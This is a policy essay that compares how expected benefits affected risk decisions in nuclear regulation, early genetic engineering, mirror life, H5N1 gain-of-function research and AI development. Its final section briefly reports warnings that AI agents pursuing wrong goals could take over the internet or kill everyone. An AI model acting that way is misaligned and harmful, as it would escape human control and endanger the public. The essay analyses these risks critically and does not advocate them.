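Higher demand can justify accepting somewhat more risk, but not lowering the estimate of that risk. It is a stronger argument for keeping existing reactors open than for licensing new designs faster. An existing reactor can supply a data centre now, and the commission extended the licences of 18 reactors, with a combined capacity of nearly 17 gigawatts, in the year to May 2026. A reactor that is still being designed will take years to build, and data-centre developers may have found other sources of power by then. An argument for faster licensing based on AI demand therefore needs to compare new reactors with gas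 plants, solar farms with batteries, and data centres that use less power when the grid is strained.

### Applying the three checks

The commission mostly passes the first check, whether its risk estimate followed the evidence, because it kept the linear model and its main reasons for proposing to drop ALARA were cost and inconsistent enforcement. In 2021 it had rejected petitions to abandon both.

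The commission's case for the new accident standard is weaker. It argues that scientists have probably overestimated the cancer risk from doses below 10 rem, even though it found no better model to replace the linear one. It also refers to evidence that cells adapt to low doses but, as Nuclear News points out, cites no source. The commission thus lowers its estimate of the danger without the kind of evidence it required for replacing the linear model.

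The commission considered keeping ALARA and clarifying what it means, but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently. It also declined to adopt higher general dose limits, which a government laboratory had recommended. However, it has not shown that removing ALARA would bring much additional benefit. It estimates that companies and regulators would save about $10.5 million a year. The commission prices each person-rem of exposure at $5,200, so, ignoring inflation, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year, or roughly one expected death, would cancel those savings. The proposal's summary of costs and benefits gives no figure for added exposure. Savings on new reactors might be much larger if designers knew how much shielding to install, but the commission did not estimate those savings either.

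The commission did fairly well on disclosure. It published its reasoning and cancer risk calculations and invited the public to respond. Its proposal includes some evidence that weakens the case for relaxing the rules, though Bahadori said it overlooks key studies that support the linear model. The Energy Department did worse because, as Zhang reported, it removed ALARA from its regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking. Outsiders therefore had no formal chance to challenge its reasons before the change took effect.

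## Why were the first limits on genetic engineering relaxed?

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together. They cut out a gene with enzymes, splice it into a carrier such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) and put the carrier into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies.

In 1974 biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments because they could not tell how dangerous they were. By 1982 US officials had lifted most of the limits that followed, while companies were preparing to sell insulin made by engineered bacteria. Officials lowered their estimate of the danger as hopes for the technology rose.

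### A pause that scientists chose

At a January 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, Francis Black of Yale argued that researchers trying to control cancer should accept some risk. He said the lives saved might justify even five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, objected that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the research and would get none of the fame. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in 1975, reprints the exchange in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

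In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Watson and eight other American scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a harmful gene might spread. The eleven scientists admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

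About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. The organisers had asked speakers to play down the benefits, the opposite of benefit framing. Watson called for an end to the pause without the strict categories that one panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, an organiser, asked him what had changed in six months.

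Participants at the Asilomar conference voted to resume most work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match four levels of estimated risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Some work had to wait, including experiments with toxin genes and large cultures (more than ten litres) that made potentially harmful products.

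NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines covered research that NIH funded, and other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies did not have to follow them. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the bacterial geneticist Roy Curtiss warned at a public hearing that people might think the scientists drafting the rules had a vested interest in them.

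### Insulin, companies and failed bills

Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. At the time, diabetics relied on insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs, and some people feared a shortage. Bacteria with the human insulin gene could supply as much as anyone needed. Genentech announced in September 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly began selling the insulin after US regulators approved it in 1982.

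Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls inviting leading scientists to NIH to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties they set. Scientists then lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. By October 1977, Paul Berg, who had led the call for a moratorium, opposed legislation. He argued that the evidence no longer supported his original fears and that a law would delay benefits to the public.

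In December 1978, NIH issued relaxed guidelines that exempted many experiments and lowered containment for others. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the guidelines also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In 1980, NIH moved most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to the lowest level of containment. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee decided to keep them mandatory for researchers with NIH funding.

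### The scientists' account

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) attribute the relaxation to growing knowledge of modified organisms. Officials started with strict rules and loosened them as scientists learned more.

The turning point was a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in gut infections reviewed what could happen if K-12 escaped. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually died out within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it cause disease by giving it genes from harmful bacteria. It therefore seemed very unlikely to become harmful by accident, since a bacterium needs many traits at once to infect people and spread. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told NIH that the participants agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen through this kind of genetic engineering.

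NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested one of the fears. They put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into K-12. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Injections of some forms of the hybrid DNA did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The experiment supported the view that bacteria carrying viral DNA were less dangerous than the virus, though it covered only one virus and one type of host.

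### Wright's account

The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016) that the controversy ended through "the exertion of social interests", including those of governments, companies and scientists, and not because anyone had solved the technical problems. In her view, scientists who wanted to continue their work and companies that wanted to sell products narrowed the debate to questions that suited them.

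The Falmouth workshop gives some support to the charge of narrowing. One Asilomar panel had listed three dangers: bacteria might make a toxic product, they might become more virulent or spread to new environments, or the new DNA might enter plant or animal cells. Gorbach's conclusion mainly addressed the second. A bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still harm a laboratory worker who swallows it. Some participants also complained that his summary skipped a less settled question, whether K-12 could pass its new DNA to hardier gut bacteria.

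Gorbach summarized the workshop in a letter to NIH on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The workshop's papers, which contained the evidence, did not appear in a journal until 1978.

### Which came first?

| Year | Evidence about danger | Rules | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Early data on K-12 presented at Asilomar | Asilomar statement | |
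| 1976 | | First guidelines (June) | Genentech founded (April) |
| 1977 | Falmouth workshop (June) | Revision begins (January); committee proposes relaxed rules (September) | Bacteria make a human hormone, somatostatin |
| 1978 | Ascot workshop on viruses (January) | Relaxed rules issued (December) | Bacteria make human insulin (September) |
| 1979 | Mouse experiments published (March) | Relaxed rules take effect (January) | |

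The dates favour the scientists' account of the fear of an epidemic. NIH relaxed its rules 18 months after the Falmouth meeting and three months after the insulin announcement, but its committee had proposed the relaxation a year before that announcement. Drug companies had been asking for changes since at least November 1976, so they did not get them quickly.

However, some of the evidence was not new. Two British bacteriologists had already told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines should have consulted experts on infection, who knew how hard it would be to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. NIH was consulting such experts by 1977, and their advice was a legitimate reason to lower its estimate of the risk. But this means the first estimate was partly a mistake that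 better advice could have prevented.

Wright's account fits the rules on viruses better. At a workshop in Ascot, England, in January 1978, experts recommended lower containment for work with viral DNA, and NIH adopted most of their recommendations in the new guidelines. The results of the mouse experiments were published two months after those guidelines took effect. NIH had run the experiments itself, so its officials may have known the results earlier, but outsiders could not check them. Opponents had also sued to stop the study, and the court did not reject the suit until March 1978.

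Wright also compares the United States with Britain, where the government's advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy until about 1978, then moved closer to it as officials worried about foreign competition. This suggests that who sat on the committees, and what they hoped to gain, affected policy. But British officials also knew about the evidence from Falmouth and Ascot, so that evidence could also explain why the two countries' policies converged.

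The fear of an epidemic probably faded because of the evidence, but scientific and commercial interests help explain why officials relaxed the limits without waiting for better answers to the remaining questions.

### What the safety record can show

Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 1995 with no documented harm to public health. This record is good evidence that ordinary experiments rarely cause noticeable harm.

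The safety record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. If each experiment had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 99.9% chance that a million experiments caused none. But if such a disaster killed a million people, the expected toll from those experiments would be 1,000 deaths. The record also comes largely from work that the rules allowed, so it can't show that the experiments scientists put off would have been safe. Fredrickson argues that neither this record nor the discoveries that followed should affect how people judge Asilomar.

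### The three checks applied

The relaxation largely passes the first check, because NIH lowered its estimate of the epidemic danger in response to evidence and better expertise. However, it relaxed its rules on viruses before the test results were published.

The second check, on alternatives, gives a mixed result. NIH did well to consider options between a ban and complete freedom, such as weakened bacteria and several levels of containment. Advocates of bacterial insulin were less careful. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) includes critics' argument to Congress that pig insulin was adequate for most patients, and that slaughterhouses could collect more pancreases from pigs they were already killing. Clinical trials later found little difference between human and pig insulin for most patients, so the additional benefit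 was smaller than the promise of a new source of insulin suggested, though a shortage would have made it larger.

Genetically engineered bacteria can make growth hormone as well as insulin. Until 1985, doctors treated some very short children with growth hormone from human corpses. They then discovered that it had given some patients a fatal brain disease, and the bacterial hormone replaced it. Nobody had used this danger to justify relaxing the rules in 1978, but it shows that an existing treatment can turn out to be riskier than a new one.

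NIH did well on disclosure. It held public hearings, published more than 4,000 pages of documents and considered 170 letters about the final revision. It also added more members of the public to its advisory committee, though only after the most important arguments were over. The main weakness was that Gorbach's reassuring summary came out before the papers behind it were published. Scientists were also too optimistic about the benefits. Berg and Singer concede that useful products took longer to arrive than researchers had predicted at Asilomar.

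### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium, for example, would build its proteins from right-handed amino acids instead of the left-handed ones found in natural proteins.

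Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist John Glass, who has since called creating mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

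They also judged that people could get most of the benefits without creating mirror bacteria. Mirror-image molecules could be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without living cells. Mirror bacteria might make such drugs more cheaply. That added benefit is small compared with a possible global catastrophe, so even a low probability of disaster would be enough reason not to create them.

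Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss limits on mirror-life research, and some want governments to ban or heavily restrict it, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research also covers mirror organisms. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to create a mirror organism in 10 to 30 years.

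Agreeing not to build a mirror organism is easier than agreeing which steps towards one to rule out. Researchers would like to make a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could produce long mirror-image proteins for medicine, but making one would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Restraint has been easy so far because no company sells anything that depends on mirror organisms, and Wright's account suggests that restraint would weaken if one did.

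The 1974 scientists overestimated some dangers, and those who warned against mirror life may have too. But researchers in the 1970s could test their fears on a weak strain of bacteria that many laboratories already had. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a mirror bacterium without first creating one. Researchers can still study mirror molecules and how immune systems respond to them, and the results could strengthen or weaken the case for a ban.

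## Did the hope of better vaccines justify making viruses more dangerous?

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 feared creating a dangerous germ by accident. In 2011 two teams of virologists deliberately made a deadly bird flu easier to spread, hoping to learn how to prevent a pandemic. Such work became known as gain-of-function research of concern, meaning research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 40 million, and experts still disagree about whether the research has helped produce any vaccines.

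### The ferret experiments

The H5N1 flu virus kills large numbers of birds and occasionally infects people who handle them. *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Fauci's (2012) testimony to the US Senate, cites World Health Organization reports of about 600 confirmed human cases between 2003 and April 2012, nearly 60% of them fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, because people with mild infections seldom get tested. The virus rarely passed between people. If it began to spread as easily as seasonal flu and remained nearly as deadly, it could cause a worse pandemic than the one in 1918, which killed at least 50 million people.

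Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve in nature to spread through the air between mammals. They altered the virus and tested it in ferrets, the best animal model of human flu. Both teams produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets. This suggested that a similar strain could arise naturally, though it might not spread as well among people.

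Fouchier argued that the result should push countries to eradicate the virus in birds, according to Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma* (2012). NIH had helped to fund both teams, and three of its senior officials expected further benefits. In *A flu virus risk worth taking*, Fauci, Nabel and Collins (2011) wrote that health officials could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and spot a threat months sooner. They added that manufacturers could then start work on a vaccine before an outbreak, and that researchers might find new targets for drugs.

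The article acknowledged that weighing the benefits against the risks was "not simple" and that the ferret results might not apply to people. But it gave no estimate of the chance of an accident and did not address whether safer research could deliver the same benefits. Fauci ran NIH's infectious disease institute and Collins ran NIH, so both were defending work their own organisation had funded.

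A federal advisory board on biosecurity first recommended that journals leave out details that could help someone copy the experiments. In March 2012, after receiving revised papers and a security briefing, the board voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the other.

### Pauses and reviews

In January 2012, Kawaoka, Fouchier and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of H5N1 research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Later in 2012, Fauci, who had already called the risk worth taking, argued in *Research on Highly Pathogenic H5N1 Influenza Virus* that the pause should continue until critical questions about the reasons for doing the experiments were resolved.

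*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), a history by a RAND analyst, describes the rules that followed. From 2013 the US health department would fund such experiments on H5N1 only if, among other conditions, the virus could arise naturally, the question mattered greatly for public health, and there was no safer way to answer it. Epstein considers the condition about natural origins the most important. If a virus would never arise outside a laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and the research becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

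In 2014 government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. None of these accidents involved making a virus more dangerous, but they showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and compared safer methods. Another group, which included Kawaoka and Fouchier, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that its unpredictable results made risk-benefit analysis difficult. But if the benefits are that hard to predict, it is also hard to know that they outweigh the risks.

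That October the government stopped funding experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It allowed exceptions for urgent work, and commissioned a risk-benefit study from the company Gryphon Scientific. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, which Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, built around eight considerations:

- how important the research question is;
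- whether the research is likely to answer it and bring benefits that outweigh the risks;
- whether safer research would do as well;
- how manageable the risks are;
- whether the people at risk share the benefits;
- whether the decision reflects the public's values;
- how good the evidence is;
- whether other countries accept the research.

Selgelid treated these as matters of degree rather than pass-or-fail tests. A study can do well on some and badly on others, which places it somewhere on a scale from praiseworthy to unacceptable. This is more realistic than a yes-or-no rule, but it does not tell a funding agency where on the scale to stop funding studies. Under this approach, greater benefits can also justify risks that are harder to manage, so exaggerating the benefits would make a dangerous study look more acceptable.

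In January 2017 the White House issued guidance for a review system with similar conditions. The health department adopted its own version that December, ending the pause on its funding. A project's potential benefits now had to justify its potential risks. Epstein notes that the recommendation behind this condition did not require the benefits to be specific, achievable or likely, so vague gains in knowledge might have justified any amount of risk. He thinks the requirement that the virus be a plausible natural threat reduced this problem.

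Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of this research was not being reviewed.

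### One in a thousand or one in 33 billion

In *mBio*, a microbiology journal, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that each laboratory doing this research for a year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They began with US accident records for 2004 to 2010, which listed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They then multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak:

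0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 0.1%

The estimates assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. At the low end, a 0.01% chance of 17 million deaths amounts to about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. At the high end, a 0.1% chance of 1.6 billion deaths amounts to 1.6 million. The published range was similar, at 2,000 to 1.4 million.

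Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory. He calculated that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure by adjusting the earlier estimate in several steps:

| Reason for a lower estimate | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
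|---|---:|---|
| No virus caused any of the recorded infections, so he counted fewer than one instead of four | 4 | Accident records |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment and training | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Studies of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any possible exposure | 5 | Studies of flu drugs |
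| Infected staff shed less virus because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine reduces contacts from about 100 people to one at most | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption based on ferret tests |

Together these steps divide the risk by about 40 million. The last three, which concern what happens after someone catches the virus, account for a factor of 20,000.

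Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to one with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff. If we count only the cabinets and training, the vaccine and the drugs, and assume they work as he expected, the risk falls to between 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 120,000 per laboratory-year. With the same assumptions about deaths as before, the expected toll is between about 12 and 13,000 deaths per laboratory-year. A careful laboratory could therefore be much safer than the 2014 estimate suggests and still impose a serious risk on the public.

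He reached his much lower figure by multiplying the safeguards' effects as if they would fail independently, but the drugs and the quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If staff missed one exposure in ten, and a worker infected this way got no drugs, went home and shed the usual amount of virus, the risk would be about 5,000 times higher, or one in 6.6 million per year. Missed exposures would then account for far more of the risk than accidents the laboratory handles correctly.

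The estimate in the first row of the table is also weak. Fouchier counted only infections caused by viruses, but still divided by all the workers in the records, including those who never handled a virus. He also left out theft and deliberate release. As with the collider estimates discussed earlier, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is much greater than one in 33 billion.

The higher estimates are also questionable because they rely on a 60% death rate, which comes from counting only confirmed H5N1 cases. Fouchier reported that no ferrets had died after catching the virus through the air. But even a 1% death rate gives the low-end estimate of 1,700 expected deaths, which is not negligible. Publishing the experiments could add to the risk, because other laboratories may repeat them with weaker precautions.

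The 2016 Gryphon study's risk estimate was much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that the study put the annual chance of an accident in this research causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States, rather than for a single laboratory. The study also estimated that an escaped natural flu strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. If a modified virus killed as many, the expected toll would be 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

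Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled Gryphon's probability to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that other countries do three-quarters of the research. This gave a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They describe their estimates as rough.

### How much benefit would be enough?

Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. A small improvement in preparedness could therefore save many lives, though that doesn't excuse adding to the danger.

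If a laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of causing an outbreak as deadly as the next natural pandemic, each year of its research would have to reduce that pandemic's death toll by the same percentage to offset the expected deaths from an outbreak. If the pandemic would otherwise kill 10 million people, the research would have to save 1,000 to 10,000 of them. Getting a vaccine a month sooner might easily do that. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have to save about 100 times as many people, and more still if the escaped virus were deadlier than the natural one.

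Even if the critics' risk figures are right, the hoped-for benefits would be large enough to justify some of this research. It is harder to know whether those benefits are real and whether safer research could provide them.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that safer research would be a better route to vaccines than making viruses more dangerous. Scientists can model viral proteins on computers, test single proteins, use viruses that cannot reproduce, or compare natural human and bird strains. These methods are usually cheaper, so researchers can study many more variants. Funding could also support a universal flu vaccine, which would work against whichever strain emerged.

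Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of how flu spreads will eventually require experiments with whole viruses. They suggested using seasonal strains, to which many people already have some immunity. But experiments with seasonal flu cannot show directly whether H5N1 could spread through the air.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as an alternative. The 2013 rules required reviewers to consider whether a safer method could answer "the same scientific question". If the question is whether H5N1 can become airborne in mammals, making an airborne strain may be the only direct way to find out. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted reviewers to consider whether safer work could achieve the same public health benefit. By that standard, developing a universal vaccine counts as an alternative, even if it reveals nothing about how H5N1 might evolve. Their standard is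 better for judging an experiment that is justified as a way to save lives.

### What the research has delivered

The promise of earlier warnings depended on timely genetic data, which was scarce from the start. Countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu between 2008 and 2013, almost all of them H5N1, but Lipsitch and Galvani found only about 1,400 complete or partial genetic sequences of bird H5N1 from that period in a major public database. Most were over eight months old when they became available, so a list of worrying mutations could hardly provide a warning months in advance.

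The same mutation can also have different effects in different strains. When researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 strains, the viruses did not gain the expected abilities. And governments may not act on a warning. Many live bird markets in China stayed open after tests showed that H7N9, another bird flu, could spread through the air between ferrets.

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from Cambodia, where H5N1 infected 26 people in 2013 and killed 14. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017) reports that investigators found viruses that partly matched the laboratory strains. The World Health Organization then coordinated work on a possible vaccine, and the quick response may have brought a vaccine at least a month closer. But the virus turned out not to have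 spread between people, and nobody can show that the response prevented a pandemic. Adam and colleagues concluded that the expected benefits had "yet to materialize".

In 2023, 156 virologists defended gain-of-function research in several journals. They argued that it had helped produce approved medical products, including some COVID-19 vaccines, and that the riskier experiments had shown that H5N1 and bat coronaviruses could threaten people. Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that the vaccines came from harmless kinds of genetic modification, and that none of the approved products they cited came from making a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. He thought the riskier work's main benefit was basic knowledge, which can have unforeseen uses.

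The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the same disagreement three years later. For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), auditors reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them considered the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether the research had helped lead to vaccines and treatments. One supporter said it had helped scientists grow the COVID-19 virus quickly and test whether a vaccine worked. An opponent said companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, not those made in laboratories.

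Eight experts are too few to represent the field, and the split does not mean there is a 50% chance that the research works. The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as success. Some sources in GAO's review credited the research with adding to knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while others counted only direct contributions to a product. The looser standard is fair for judging basic science, but officials in 2011 had promised earlier detection and a head start on vaccines, and there is little evidence that the ferret experiments led to either.

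### Accidents and the origin of COVID-19

Nobody has definitively traced an outbreak to gain-of-function research of concern. GAO found no confirmed case in the literature, and seven of its eight experts knew of none. The eighth said such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", and one of the seven considered a laboratory accident possible.

The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed from bats to people through another animal at a market in Wuhan. But the city also has a major coronavirus institute, where researchers had combined parts of different bat viruses in a project partly funded by NIH. NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it. That would not rule out an accident in other work. Epstein found no definitive evidence for either explanation.

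Bahry criticises scientists for dismissing a laboratory origin too early. In March 2020 several prominent virologists wrote that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible, although they had privately discussed their suspicions with the heads of NIH and other funders. He argues that this damaged public trust. His criticism does not show that the virus came from a laboratory.

The 1977 flu epidemic may have begun with research. Lipsitch and Galvani say that scientists suspect a laboratory accident, while Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened and that containment was much weaker then. The epidemic came decades before the ferret experiments, so it is better evidence of the dangers of handling flu viruses than of the dangers of the new research.

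As with the early genetic engineering experiments, the lack of a confirmed disaster is only weak evidence that the risk is low. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 laboratory infections recorded in the US between 2004 and 2010 spread to another person. But none of them involved a virus, so they provide little evidence about how an airborne flu would spread.

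### The 2026 funding ban

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. The government's July 2026 policy makes the ban permanent and replaces the earlier review systems. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims to make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to vaccines and drugs, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The ban also covers other outcomes, such as enabling a pathogen to infect new hosts or recreating an extinct one.

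Researchers whose work could have such a result may still get funding, but independent reviewers must first check that the project stays outside the banned category. The review should normally take no more than 90 days. Agencies can request a 30-day review if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work is necessary in a declared health emergency or critical to national security. Institutions that break the rules could lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years.

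The policy says it does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's potential contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm. But the policy bans funding for dangerous research outright, so it is unclear how this would help a project that otherwise meets the definition of such research. The 2017 guidance was clearer because it specifically exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production.

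The American Society for Microbiology says the broad categories could obstruct the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and better training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap a new review board would fill. One possible answer is that the old system may have missed most of the research it was meant to examine, since it carried out four reviews in seven years. This is a better argument for reviewing more projects than for banning them.

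The ban's effect on safety also depends on where the research goes. The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories at institutions that receive no federal money, and the government says it would need a new law to stop all such work in the United States. If projects moved to laboratories with weaker precautions, the ban would reduce risk by less.

Infection Control Today reported in August that the policy would take effect in mid-November 2026. The earlier suspension remains in force until agencies issue their own guidance and set up the new reviews.

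### Applying the three checks

The record is mixed on the first check, whether the risk estimate followed the evidence. Selgelid quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Cohen (2012) reports in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* that by March 2012 Fouchier and Fauci were urging people to rethink the threat. Fouchier had by then clarified his data, which was a legitimate reason to change the estimate. His 2015 figure is harder to defend because it depends heavily on assumptions, including a tenfold reduction whose true size he admitted was unknown. He disclosed that he worked in the field and received funding for it, which gave readers a reason to check those assumptions but did not prove them wrong.

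The defence of the experiments in 2011 fails the second check because its baseline was learning nothing about how H5N1 might spread, rather than doing safer research. Later rules required a comparison, but only with other ways to answer the same question. The 2026 ban cites the potential benefit of medical countermeasures but includes no estimate of what the country might lose by stopping the research, or of how much danger the ban would remove.

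Disclosure improved after 2011 and then stalled. The government held public meetings and commissioned the Gryphon study, which estimated far higher risks than Fouchier had. But the health department has shared little about how it reviews individual projects. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department publish more about who does the reviews and how they apply the criteria, but the department had not done so by December 2025. The new policy requires the independent reviewers to publish their recommendations every year, except for sensitive information. Outsiders will be able to judge those decisions only if the reports also explain the risks and benefits behind them.

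## How have promised cures and growth affected the AI risks that companies and governments accept?

The virologists who made bird flu more transmissible hoped for earlier warnings and faster vaccines. The heads of the largest AI companies promise much more, including cures for most diseases, and some of them also see a substantial chance of catastrophe. But benefits are seldom their only reason for going ahead. Company leaders also say rivals would build the technology anyway, and governments that rejected or postponed AI rules have cited cost, foreign competition and flaws in the rules.

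### Cures, abundance and the chance of disaster

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also warned in the essay that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents pursuing the wrong goals might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

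Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed this. Rivalry and benefits such as cures may be reasons to accept more risk, but the third reason is an estimate of the risk itself.

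Amodei thinks the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with fixed odds. "With the right choices, we can make them very small," he writes of the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

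It is also a claim about what careful developers could achieve, not a forecast of what they will do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Both men could be right if developers make bad choices.

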